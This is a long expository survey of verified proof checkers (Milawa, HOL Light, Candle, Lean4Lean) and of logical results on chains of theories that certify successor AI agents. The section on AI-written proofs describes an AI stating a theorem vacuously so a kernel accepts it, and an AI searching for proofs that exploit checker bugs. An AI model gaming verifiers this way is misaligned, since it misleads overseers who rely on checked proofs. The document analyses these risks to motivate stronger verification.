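A proof that spells out every step in a logic's most basic rules can be too large to build, but a checker that accepts bigger steps is more complicated and harder to trust.

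### Milawa's ladder of checkers

Jared Davis's prover Milawa, described in a 2009 dissertation, verifies a sequence of increasingly capable checkers. As Davis describes it on his website, Kookamara, a simple checker A verifies a checker B, B verifies C, and so on, so anyone who trusts A can trust them all.

Level 1 accepts only the primitive rules of Milawa's logic. These do not include the step from "A or B" to "B or A", so a Level 1 proof has to derive it from other rules each time. Level 2 accepts it as a single step, along with 25 other derived rules. Level 11 accepts whole sequences of Milawa's proof-finding methods as one step.

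Before Milawa replaces its current checker, the user must give that checker a proof of a fidelity claim: whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of that formula exists. To prove this, Davis wrote functions that expand each new kind of step into primitive steps, and proved that their output is always a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. Milawa can then accept the new steps without running these functions.

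Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof at each level to show the effect. They measured its size in millions of cells, the pairs that make up data in the programming language Lisp.

| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
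| 9 | Simple rewriting of formulas | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The check took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. The gain varies from proof to proof.

The fidelity proof for Level 2 had to use primitive rules throughout. It contains 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 gigabytes, while the proofs for the whole ladder contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 gigabytes. Davis had to choose levels that were each powerful enough to shorten later proofs but simple enough for the level below to verify.

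### Why the ladder can continue indefinitely

Let Pr_1(φ) mean that Level 1 can prove φ, and let Pr_new(φ) mean the same for a new checker. Compare two statements about the new checker:

- Fidelity: Pr_new(φ) → Pr_1(φ).
- Reflection: Pr_new(φ) → φ.

Suppose the new checker is an exact copy of Level 1. Fidelity then becomes "if Level 1 proves φ, then Level 1 proves φ", which is trivial. Reflection becomes "if Level 1 proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, Level 1 can prove this only when it already proves φ. A chain of checkers built on fidelity can therefore have any number of levels without losing strength. All of Milawa's levels prove the same theorems, but the higher levels do so with shorter proofs.

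Fidelity establishes relative soundness, meaning that the new checker is sound if Level 1 is, but it provides no evidence that Level 1 is sound. It also requires some trust in Level 1's proof of the fidelity claim. The claim is that every accepted proof has a corresponding Level 1 proof. This is a Π2 sentence, so a theory that is merely consistent could prove it when it is false. Davis's expansion functions reduce this risk. If such a function always halts, a finite calculation would expose any case where its output is invalid, so a consistent Level 1 cannot wrongly prove that the output is always valid.

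Some harmless checkers cannot join the ladder, such as one that accepts φ whenever it receives a Level 1 proof of "Level 1 proves φ". If Level 1 is sound, this checker accepts only statements that Level 1 already proves, but Löb's theorem prevents Level 1 from proving the checker's fidelity claim. The program B in Payor's 2025 result rejected a safe successor for the same reason.

Milawa's logic also cannot prove in advance that every checker it proves faithful is faithful. If it could, then for any checker C it would prove "if C is provably faithful in this logic, then C is faithful". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every checker faithful, including one that accepts everything.

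This limits how much fidelity helps an agent that must approve its successor. Suppose A0 reasons in T0, and its successor uses a faithful new checker. A0 can prove that whenever the successor's checker accepts "raising the barriers is safe", T0 also proves it. A0 cannot conclude from this that raising them is safe, but the engineers can if they trust T0. A proof of fidelity may be enough for designers who already trust the system's logic, provided the system may install new checkers without first proving in general that its logic is sound.

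### Verification down to the machine code

A chain of proof checkers, each verified by the one before it, can be no more reliable than the first. Davis and Myreen therefore used another prover, HOL4, to verify Milawa's kernel and the software that runs it. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp correctly implement the logic, and that 8,200 lines of machine code correctly execute the kernel. Together, these results show that for any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas.

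The HOL4 theorem covers every use of Milawa's ability to replace its proof checker. Milawa's own logic cannot prove this general result, but HOL4's can because it is stronger.

A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa through its entire ladder on the verified software without an error. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system. Developing and verifying the prover and its software took about four person-years.

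The verification found no error that would let Milawa prove something false. It found two minor bugs in the kernel, even though Davis had written it to be obviously correct and many careful people had read it. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other allowed definitions with malformed parameter lists.

### When the checker needs a stronger logic

HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL all implement versions of higher-order logic (HOL), which can describe numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. HOL is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

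Harrison got around this in two ways, using HOL Light to analyse a model of its own kernel. First, he added an axiom, called I, and used it to prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent. The proof needs a collection large enough to contain a version of every set that HOL can describe. Taking all the subsets of an infinite set gives a larger infinite set, and HOL cannot prove that any one collection can contain all the sets built by repeating this step. Axiom I asserts that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and also larger than the set of subsets of any set smaller than itself. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

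Second, Harrison removed HOL's axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite set exists. Ordinary HOL can prove this weaker logic consistent with no extra axiom, because the weaker logic's basic collections can all be finite. The result is useful even without the axiom of infinity, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce contradictions with or without that axiom.

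A bug in HOL Light might have produced the proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof, and Isabelle/HOL, whose code is organised very differently, can also check HOL Light's proofs. The work still had gaps, because Harrison translated the kernel's code into logic by hand and omitted its rules for introducing definitions. He also knew that a weakness in the programming language allowed programs to alter text strings that the kernel relied on.

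In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues covered the definitions and produced a verified version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. Their soundness theorem assumes, as a hypothesis rather than a new axiom of HOL, that there is a universe of sets satisfying Zermelo's axioms of set theory, apart from the axiom of infinity. To show that HOL itself has a model, they also assume that this universe contains an infinite set.

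Without the second assumption, the natural numbers can serve as the universe. Kumar and colleagues count n as a member of m if the nth binary digit of m, counting from zero on the right, is 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it represents the set containing 0 and 2. Every set in this universe is finite. Stating the second assumption as a hypothesis makes clear which theorems depend on it, but extra strength is still needed because HOL cannot prove that a suitable universe with an infinite set exists.

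### Model polymorphism

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar went beyond proving that HOL is consistent and used HOL proofs as evidence that the proved statements are true. They wrote a program for HOL4 that takes a statement φ and proves "if HOL proves φ, then φ", assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. An uncountable cardinal is strongly inaccessible if no set of that size can be built from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them.

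Only the outside verifier can use the assumption. If a successor's proofs also assumed one strongly inaccessible cardinal, its predecessor would need to assume two, and so on. The assumptions must therefore weaken with each successor, which is the same restriction that limited the agents of 2013.

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid the countdown with a technique called model polymorphism. Let L(0) mean that a universe has room for HOL's basic infinite collection. Let L(t + 1) mean that the universe is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller universe for which L(t) holds. Let Safe(t, v) mean that software version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. A version may install v only if HOL proves

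for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar show that if HOL proves this, then L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. The engineers can then verify the first version, v0, as follows.

1. They check v0 directly, apart from its updates. This establishes Safe(0, v0).
2. Suppose L(t + 1) holds. If v0 installs v, then HOL has proved the required statement about v, so Safe(t, v) holds.
3. Since v0 behaves safely until the update, Safe(t + 1, v0) holds.
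4. So for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v0).

The last line is the same condition that v0 imposes on its successors, so a successor can use the same argument and update rule. Each update uses up one universe but leaves one fewer update to cover. This resembles the parametric polymorphism of 2013, in which a theory had an unexplained number κ. Here t has a clear meaning, but the engineers must accept a much stronger assumption.

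To conclude that the system is safe through any number of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar need L(t) for every t, which requires infinitely many nested universes. They note that the existence of these universes follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger axiom that set theorists often study. They implemented the reflection principle in HOL4 but left building a self-modifying system for later work.

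They also suggested applying the idea to a prover like Milawa. The user would prove that everything a new checker accepts is true, instead of proving that it accepts only what the old checker could prove. That would allow upgrades that prove new theorems, which Milawa's rule forbids.

The table lists what each verification assumed beyond ordinary HOL.

| Verification | Result | Extra assumption |
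|---|---|---|
| Davis and Myreen | Milawa prints only true formulas | None |
| Harrison, first proof | HOL is consistent | Axiom I |
| Harrison, second proof | HOL without infinity is consistent | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | HOL's rules are sound | A universe satisfying Zermelo's axioms, apart from infinity |
| Kumar and colleagues | HOL has a model | The same universe, with an infinite set |
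| Fallenstein and Kumar, single use | If HOL proves φ, then φ | A strongly inaccessible cardinal |
| Fallenstein and Kumar, repeated use | Safety through any number of updates | L(t) for every t |

The first two rows form a short descending chain. HOL with axiom I certifies HOL, and HOL certifies Milawa's logic.

### Candle, MetaCoq and Lean4Lean

Later projects verified provers more like the ones people use. Candle, which Myreen, Kumar and others presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light verified down to its machine code. Its developers proved that it outputs only theorems of HOL. Concluding that those theorems are true still requires an assumption that HOL cannot prove.

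MetaCoq is a similar project for the prover Coq, which uses a different logic. Its developers used Coq to verify a checker for Coq's core language. They had to assume that every computation in that language ends. Coq cannot prove this, because it implies that Coq's own logic is consistent.

In 2024 Mario Carneiro introduced Lean4Lean, a second checker for the prover Lean, written in Lean itself. It could recheck Lean's main mathematical library, but Carneiro had only begun to verify the checker itself. Even an unverified second checker is useful, since an invalid proof would pass both checkers only if each had a fault that let it through.

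### Proofs written by AI

Proof checkers let people use proofs from AI systems that they do not trust. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. Readers don't need to understand how the AI found the proof, but they do need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and that the proof adds no axioms.

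The statement needs particular care when an AI wrote it as well as the proof. Suppose an AI proves "the barriers are never up while a train is on the crossing", but defines "on the crossing" so that no train ever is. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, even though the barriers could be up when a real train crosses. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out this gap in a system that uses Lean to check each step of a language model's reasoning. The kernel checks the proofs, but the language model writes the statements, and nothing checks that they cover every case.

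Yin also built a mathematics assistant in which a language model divided problems into parts and a conventional program checked the answers. The checker passed all 42 of its unit tests. On 20 problems, the assistant got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right each time. The main source of error was how the model divided the problems. For one problem with the solutions 0 and 2, the assistant proposed only 2. The checker confirmed that 2 was a solution but could not detect that 0 was missing. The test was small and used only one model, and the assistant could not have improved on that model's perfect score. The test still shows that a reliable checker can approve an incomplete answer when it is given the wrong question.

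AI also weakens an old argument for tolerating bugs in checkers. Harrison's 2006 slides present the view that such bugs are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That is plausible when people write proofs they believe in and encounter bugs only by accident. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may search for anything the checker will accept, including proofs that exploit a bug. This makes an independent second check more valuable for AI-written proofs than for human ones.

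### Where the chain ends

Yin argues that a chain of judges, each checking the one before it, can end at a kernel that checks proofs mechanically, at a definition, or at an agreed standard such as a unit of measurement. It should not end at another language model, whose errors may resemble those of the model it judges.

A chain of checkers can reasonably end at a kernel if the question is whether a proof follows the rules. Checking a proof with a kernel does not establish that the rules and axioms are sound, or that the statement proved is the one people care about. Yin acknowledges that choosing the right property to check raises the same problem one level up.

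Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt about Milawa. HOL4 or the software beneath it might have a bug that affected the verification. The processor might not match their model of it, and the unverified operating system might interfere with the program. Their formal definition of truth for Milawa's logic might also contain a mistake, so that the theorem does not mean what they intended. Kumar and colleagues found several errors of this last kind in an earlier formal description of HOL.

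Different remedies address these doubts. Another prover can recheck the HOL4 proof, and running Milawa on a different type of processor would expose some hardware faults. People can read the definitions and test them on examples. Kumar and colleagues also suggest having a verified prover check the proof of its own correctness, but they note that a prover could be faulty enough to miss errors in that proof.

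Rechecking proofs cannot remove doubt about the base logic. If HOL's axioms were inconsistent, every correct HOL checker would accept a proof of a contradiction, so agreement among checkers is not evidence that the axioms are consistent. A stronger theory can prove HOL consistent, but anyone who doubts HOL has at least as much reason to doubt a theory that includes its axioms. Confidence in the axioms has to come from understanding what they mean and from using them for a long time without finding a contradiction.

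## Which kinds of soundness can be passed on forever, 1970s–2025

Milawa's ladder of proof checkers can go on forever because no checker has to prove that another's theorems are true. If each theory in a chain does have to prove this about the next, an endless chain of sound theories is still possible when the proof only has to cover Π2 claims, such as "the software answers every request". When it has to cover Π3 claims, such as "whatever bound one sets, the error eventually stays below it", the chain cannot be endless if a program can list its theories.

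### Gaifman's question

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which contains PA and proves that the next is consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently showed that it could. As Łełyk and Walsh state the result, the theories can even be sound. The chain that Christiano and Fallenstein built for AI agents in 2013 is another such sequence.

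Their theorem also explains why PA could not prove every link of that chain in a single general statement. If PA proves that every theory in such a list proves the next one consistent, then the theories are inconsistent.

### Visser's chain

Proving the next theory consistent is enough only for claims of the form "this never happens". Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied a chain with much stronger certificates, in which each theory proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next. The theories are defined as follows:

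- T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)) if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.
- T_n = PA otherwise.

If ZF is consistent, the first line applies to every n. The consistency proof for the theories resembles Fallenstein's. If the first contradiction in ZF had code N, T_0 would be PA plus N rounds of uniform reflection, a theory that ZF proves consistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff arrived at almost the same chain 25 years later, but their condition tests only the number n, while Visser's tests every number up to n. The argument from Löb's theorem that applied to their 2013 chain shows that every theory in Visser's chain also proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, this is a false Σ1 sentence, so the theories are consistent but not 1-consistent.

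Visser contrasts rising progressions, which develop by continued reflection, with descending ones, which "rest on presumption". In this chain the presumption is partly false. One of the axioms of T_0 is "if T_1 proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". This axiom is false because T_1 proves that ZF is inconsistent, but ZF is consistent.

### An endless chain for Π2 claims

Pakhomov and Walsh looked for the strongest kind of soundness that a computable chain can pass on without such falsehoods. They found an endless chain in which every theory is Π2-sound and proves that the next one is too. Each theory T_n consists of EA and an axiom stating that there is a number p with two properties:

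- p encodes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence.
- After p − n rounds of Π2 reflection over EA, the resulting theory is still Π2-sound.

IΣ2 is sound, so no such p exists and the axiom is false. But EA can refute only particular candidates for p. Given any number, EA can check whether it encodes a proof in IΣ2 of a Σ1 sentence and, if it does, confirm that the sentence is true. T_n can therefore prove that p is greater than n, so at least one round of reflection is left, and T_n uses it to prove that T_(n+1) is Π2-sound. Each step leaves one fewer round, but the rounds never run out because p would have to be larger than every actual number.

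A theory with a false axiom may still prove no false sentences of some classes. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so it proves no false Π1 sentences. Similarly, IΣ2 plus the false claim that IΣ2 is not Π2-sound proves no false Π2 sentences. Pakhomov and Walsh show that this theory proves the extra axiom of every T_n, so each T_n is also Π2-sound. But each T_n proves a false Σ2 sentence, namely that IΣ2 proves some false Σ1 sentence.

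A more recent construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids the false axioms. Let S be a sound theory that proves PA stays 1-consistent through any finite number of rounds of adding 1-consistency as an axiom. In their chain, T_n is PA plus the axiom "T_(n+1) is 1-consistent" if S proves no false Σ1 sentence by a proof with code up to n. Otherwise T_n is just PA.

A program can list the axioms of these theories. It finds the Σ1 sentences that S proves using proofs with the first n codes, searches for an example that makes each sentence true, and adds the extra axiom once it has found all the examples. Since S is sound, every search succeeds. Łełyk and Walsh prove that all the theories are 1-consistent, or equivalently Π2-sound. The extra axioms are therefore true, and since PA is sound, so is every theory in the chain.

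If an agent's goal is for a server to answer every request, an agent that uses T_n can thus approve a successor that uses T_(n+1), which can approve one that uses T_(n+2), and so on forever. The agents in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain could not do this, because each could prove only that the next theory was consistent.

### The procrastination paradox again

The procrastination paradox is an apparent obstacle to such a chain. In the paradox, each agent presses a button unless it finds a proof that a later agent will. If each theory proves that the next is right about what will eventually happen, every agent seems to have a reason to wait, but whether they all do depends on how long they can search for a proof.

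Suppose each agent has a fixed time limit for its proof search. A finite calculation then settles whether a given agent presses the button, so "some later agent will press it" is a Σ1 sentence. The theories in the chain prove no false Σ1 sentences, so if nobody ever pressed the button, A_0 could not have found a proof that a later agent would, and would have pressed it itself. Therefore, some agent presses it. Each theory can still carry out the argument for waiting, but the proofs become so long that some agents run out of time before finding them.

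Now suppose that an oracle tells each agent whether a proof of any length exists. An agent presses the button only if there is no proof, which is a Π1 condition, so "some later agent will press it" is a Σ2 sentence. If each theory proved that the next was sound for Σ2 sentences, each would prove that a later agent will press the button. The oracle would then report a proof to every agent, so nobody would press the button and every theory would have proved a false Σ2 sentence. Soundness for Σ2 sentences is equivalent to Π3 soundness, so in any infinite chain of Π3-sound theories that a program can list, at least one theory cannot prove that the next is Π3-sound.

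### Why Π3 soundness cannot be passed on forever

Pakhomov and Walsh prove this with a short argument from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let E be the sentence "some program lists an endless chain of theories containing EA, the first theory is Π3-sound, and each theory proves that the next is Π3-sound". They show that EA + E proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem EA + E is inconsistent.

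1. Reason in EA + E, and remove T_0 from the chain. A program can still list the remaining theories T_1, T_2 and so on.
2. Let L be the sentence "every theory in the shortened list contains EA and proves that the next is Π3-sound". L is true. It is also a Π2 sentence, because it states that for every link there is a proof.
3. Since T_0 is Π3-sound, it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. So T_0 + L is consistent.
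4. T_0 proves that T_1 is Π3-sound. Combined with L, this means that the shortened list is itself a chain of the kind that E describes. So T_0 + L proves E.
5. T_0 contains EA, so EA + E is consistent.

By Gödel's theorem, EA + E is therefore inconsistent. This means that EA disproves E, and since EA is sound, no such chain exists.

The proof needs Π3 soundness in step 3. If T_0 were only Π2-sound, we would know that it was consistent with every true Π1 sentence, but not necessarily with L, which is Π2. If EA proves L, then T_0 proves it too, and the step only requires T_0 to be consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh use this version to give a new proof that the base theory cannot prove all the links at once in any endless chain of consistent theories.

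Łełyk and Walsh point out that, with the usual definition of a proof, the argument needs a base theory slightly stronger than EA. PA is more than strong enough.

The theorem also shows that replacing ψ(n) with a better condition could not have repaired Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. Their certificates cover every formula, including Π3 formulas, and any computable endless chain with such certificates must start from a theory that proves a false Π3 sentence.

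### Chains that no program can list

The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a more complicated list of theories could avoid this result. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the list. If a program produces the list, T_n can prove which theory T_(n+1) is, so different descriptions give the same answer. If no program can produce it, T_n may prove that "the next theory" is sound without being able to prove which theory that is.

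A chain can be described axiom by axiom, using a formula that means "k is the code of an axiom of T_n". Each T_n must then prove that the theory whose axioms satisfy this formula for n + 1 is Π3-sound. Łełyk and Walsh construct an endless chain of this kind with a Π1 formula, and prove that no Σ1 formula describes one.

The other way to describe a chain is program by program, using a formula that means "program k lists the axioms of T_n". T_n must prove that whichever program satisfies the formula for n + 1 lists the axioms of a Π3-sound theory. Under this requirement, a Π2 formula can describe an endless chain, but no Σ2 formula can.

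An early version of their axiom-by-axiom chain, which follows the same plan as their chain for Π2 claims, shows why the description matters. T_n is PA plus the axiom "T_(n+1) is 2-consistent" if a certain sound theory has no proof with code up to n of a false Σ2 sentence. No program can check this condition in general, but it holds for every n. So each T_n is PA plus one axiom, and a short program could print these axioms in order.

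This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. T_n proves that the theory that fits the description is 2-consistent, but not every T_n can prove that PA plus the next printed axiom fits it, because that would require proving that the condition holds. Similarly, a railway inspector could certify "whichever controller passed last night's test" without being able to tell whether the controller in the cabinet was the one that passed.

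An agent about to hand over control needs a certificate for the particular program it will start. Łełyk and Walsh also consider such certificates, in which T_n proves that program k lists a 2-consistent theory, where k is the actual next program. They show that no Σ2 formula describes an endless chain with these certificates if each theory can also prove that the description picks out some next program. In any case, if each agent computes its successor without outside input, a program can list the whole chain by simulating the agents in turn, so the original impossibility theorem applies.

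### Theories about sets of numbers

For a still stronger kind of soundness, no description helps. ACA0 is a theory about numbers and sets of numbers. Its main axioms state that for any property defined by a formula of arithmetic, there is a set of all the numbers with that property. ACA0 proves the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as PA.

A Π11 sentence starts with "for every set of numbers" and continues with an arithmetical statement about that set. Because a set of numbers can encode an endless sequence, examples include "this ordering has no endless descent" and "this program eventually stops on every endless sequence of numbers given as input". A theory is Π11-sound if all its Π11 theorems are true.

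*Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) gives a short proof that there is no endless sequence of Π11-sound theories containing ACA0 in which each proves that the next is Π11-sound. A program can list the axioms of each theory, but the sequence itself can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof again removes the first theory and applies Gödel's theorem. This time a set of numbers can encode any sequence of theories, so the statement about the shortened chain begins "there is a set of numbers". A Π11-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of this form, even if no program can list the set.

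The table collects these results. Except in the row on uniform reflection, "yes" means that the theories actually have the property their predecessors prove they have.

| What each theory proves about the next | How one describes the chain | Can the chain be endless? | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | With a program | Yes, and the theories can be sound | Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay |
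| It is consistent | With a program, and PA proves every link at once | No | Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay |
| It is Π2-sound | With a program | Yes, and the theories can be sound | Pakhomov and Walsh; sound version from Łełyk and Walsh |
| It is Π3-sound | With a program | No | Pakhomov and Walsh |
| It is Π3-sound | Axiom by axiom | Yes with a Π1 formula, no with a Σ1 formula | Łełyk and Walsh |
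| It is Π3-sound | Program by program | Yes with a Π2 formula, no with a Σ2 formula | Łełyk and Walsh |
| Uniform reflection holds for it | With a program | Yes, but the theories are unsound | Visser |
| It is Π11-sound, for theories containing ACA0 | In any way | No | Pakhomov and Walsh |

### Reflection rank as a budget

Every chain of the last kind ends, which limits the chains of successors that can follow a Π11-sound theory containing ACA0. Pakhomov and Walsh measure this limit with the theory's reflection rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every theory containing ACA0 that the theory can prove Π11-sound.

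ACA0 has rank 0, because it cannot prove even the consistency of any theory containing ACA0. One round of Π11 reflection over ACA0 gives a theory of rank 1, and α rounds give a theory of rank α, whose proof-theoretic ordinal is ε_α.

Suppose each agent in a chain approves its successor by proving that the successor's theory is Π11-sound. Each replacement then lowers the rank by at least 1, so an agent of rank 5 can have at most five successors. From rank ω upwards, the rank falls as it did for the 2013 agents that used rounds of uniform reflection. For example, an agent of rank ω must choose a successor of some finite rank n, which leaves at most n further replacements.

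The result about ranks shows that, if the certificates are this strong, no other choice of Π11-sound theories would avoid the countdown of 2013. Walsh notes that the ranks of these theories are exactly the computable ordinals. There is therefore no highest rank, but every chain eventually ends, whatever rank it starts from.

The rank is only an upper limit on the number of successors. Walsh points out that there are infinitely many theories none of which can prove the Π11-soundness of another. A theory of rank 7 may be unable to prove the Π11-soundness of a particular theory of rank 3.

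A theory with a rank may also be unsound. For example, ACA0 + ¬Con(ACA0) has rank 0, because if it could certify a theory containing ACA0, it would prove Con(ACA0) and contradict its own axiom.

Adding one true axiom can raise a theory's rank from 0 to a very large ordinal. Pakhomov and Walsh take an ordering L whose length is a very large computable ordinal, and let L* be L restricted to the numbers below the first one that codes a proof of a contradiction in ACA0. Since ACA0 is consistent, L* equals L. But ACA0 plus the axiom that L* is a well-ordering has rank 0, because ACA0 + ¬Con(ACA0) proves that axiom. Adding the true statement that L and L* have the same length raises the rank to at least the length of L. An agent's budget therefore depends on how much it can prove about its axioms, not only on whether they are true.

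This sensitivity disappears for theories that contain ACA0⁺, which adds to ACA0 the axiom that every set of numbers belongs to some model of ACA0 whose numbers are the ordinary ones. If such a theory is Π11-sound, its rank equals its proof-theoretic ordinal, which does not change when one adds a true sentence of the form "there is a set such that ...". This equality is compatible with the formula for α rounds of reflection because some ordinals satisfy ε_α = α.

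Walsh observes that in ordinary mathematics, a proof that a theory is consistent often also establishes that it is Π11-sound. If every certificate in a chain of Π11-sound theories did this, the chain would have to end, even if nobody needed Π11 soundness. An endless chain of such theories for claims of the form "this never happens" therefore needs infinitely many certificates that do not establish Π11 soundness.

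### Which goals an endless chain can serve

"The barriers always work" is a Π1 goal, and "the server answers every request" is a Π2 goal. A program can list an endless chain of sound theories for either kind of goal. "From some day on, the barriers always work" is a Σ2 goal. Trusting a theory on all Σ2 claims requires Π3 soundness, which no computable endless chain can pass on.

The goal of eventual safety causes more trouble than the stricter goal of constant safety. If the claim that the barriers always work is false, a finite calculation can refute it, but no finite calculation can refute the claim that they will always work from some day on, because the reliable period might still begin later. As with the procrastination paradox, engineers can avoid the difficulty by naming a date. "The barriers always work from day 100" is a Π1 claim, and agents can pass on trust in such claims forever.

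The impossibility theorem concerns trust in a whole class of sentences, so it does not show that a chain must fail for one chosen goal. If PA already proves that a particular controller eventually always works, every theory containing PA proves it too, and no agent needs a certificate from its predecessor. The theorem's proof also relies on T_0 being right about a sentence that concerns the chain of theories, not barriers. A certificate that covered only one controller's behaviour might not apply to that sentence, and the theorem would then not rule out an endless chain.

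Restricting the certificate to claims about software in general would not help. Any Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for all y, R(x, y)", where a computer can check R. A program can start with x = 0 and test each y in turn. Whenever a test fails, it raises an alarm and moves to the next x. The alarms stop for good exactly when the sentence is true. A theory that is right about every claim of the form "this program eventually behaves well forever" is therefore right about every Σ2 sentence.

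The positive results also concern whole classes, and they do not guarantee that every agent can prove what it needs. If T_n proves that T_(n+1) is Π2-sound, T_n can prove the totality of a function that eventually outgrows every function that T_(n+1) can prove total. Each successor therefore loses some provably total functions, which does not happen in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain. This loss can continue forever because growth rates, unlike ordinals, can descend without end. For example, x eventually outgrows √x, which outgrows the fourth root of x. If all the theories contain PA, every successor can still prove everything that PA can. But an early agent might prove that a server always replies, while a later agent asked to approve the same server has no proof available in its theory.

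## Theories that prove a form of their own consistency, 1993–2026

Each theory in a descending chain certifies a different theory because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T). Logicians have tried to get around this limit by weakening arithmetic, by replacing truth with a looser notion, and by arguing that Con(T) is the wrong thing to prove.

### Arithmetic without a product for every pair

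An axiom stating that it is consistent with a given list of axioms is easy to write. Adding such an axiom for PA to PA itself produces an inconsistent theory, because the new theory proves its own consistency. From 1993 onwards, Dan Willard constructed theories weak enough to contain such an axiom and remain consistent.

The theories in Willard (2013), *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. They can still express facts about multiplication, because a formula that uses division defines "z is the product of x and y". A theory can prove, for example, that if z is the product of x and y, then z is also the product of y and x.

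This limits how large a number the theory can easily prove to exist. Doubling the number 2 a hundred times gives a number with 102 binary digits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with about 10^30 binary digits. Gödel's argument requires a theory to reason about proofs that describe other proofs, and the codes of such proofs are very large. According to Willard, repeated squaring reaches numbers large enough for the argument to work, while repeated addition does not.

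Giving up multiplication is not enough for a theory to prove its own consistency if proofs can use any lemma, as ordinary proofs can. Work by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay implies that even a natural theory that proves only that every number has a successor cannot prove its own consistency for such proofs. Willard found theories that can, but they do not even prove that every number has a successor.

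The theories with addition instead prove their consistency for a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau. A tableau proves a sentence by assuming its negation and breaking it into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. Tableaux use no lemmas, but Willard's theories can also prove their consistency for an extended method that allows Π1 and Σ1 lemmas. Allowing Π2 lemmas would make the consistency axiom false. One such lemma is "every number can be multiplied by 2^(2^i)". Applying it twice proves the same lemma for i + 1, so about n short steps prove that 2^(2^n) exists, which is as fast as repeated squaring.

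Willard builds a self-certifying theory from any theory A whose axioms are true, such as PA. The new theory proves all of A's Π1 theorems, with multiplication written as a relation. For each Π1 sentence Φ, it has the axiom "if p is a proof of Φ in A, then Φ". A verifier using the theory built from PA could prove every claim of the form "the software never does X" that PA proves. The 2013 paper also gives a version with finitely many axioms, but that version proves a coded form of each theorem and may be unable to derive the original theorem from it.

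Willard argues that engineers lose little, because the theories can prove that multiplication with rounding always gives a result. They can also compute the left and right halves of an exact product as two separate numbers. The restriction on lemmas seems more serious, because a proof covered by the certificate can end with a Π2 claim such as "The server answers every request" but cannot use it as a lemma.

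The evidence that the new theory is consistent comes from outside it. Willard proved that it is consistent whenever A's axioms are true.

Two verifiers that use the same theory of this kind can certify each other's consistency, but that may not be enough to show that what they prove is true. Suppose T0 proves that its copy T1 is consistent, and T1 reports a proof that the railway barriers are never up while a train passes. In PA, consistency would be enough to show that the claim is true, because if the barriers were ever up while a train passed, T1 could prove that too and would be inconsistent. Here, the code of that second proof may be so large that T0 cannot prove it exists. Willard notes that essentially no theory weaker than PA can prove, for every Π1 sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. A theory's proof of its own consistency does show that once it has proved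 a Π1 sentence, searching for a proof of the negation is pointless.

### A machine that cannot use its assistant's result

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* responds to the agents described by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and does not weaken arithmetic. A machine M reasons in a theory S and may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

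M has now established that S proves A, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer A from this. It can obtain the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. Sometimes the proof is too long to check in practice, even though M can have a short proof that a certain program would write it out.

An obvious remedy is to let a proof of "S proves A" permit the same action as a proof of A, but Weaver describes two cases that this does not cover. In one, the action requires a general claim, "for every n, A(n)", and M can prove only "for every n, S proves A(n)". To see the difference, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in S". The following argument can be carried out in S.

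1. If n is not such a code, a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(n).
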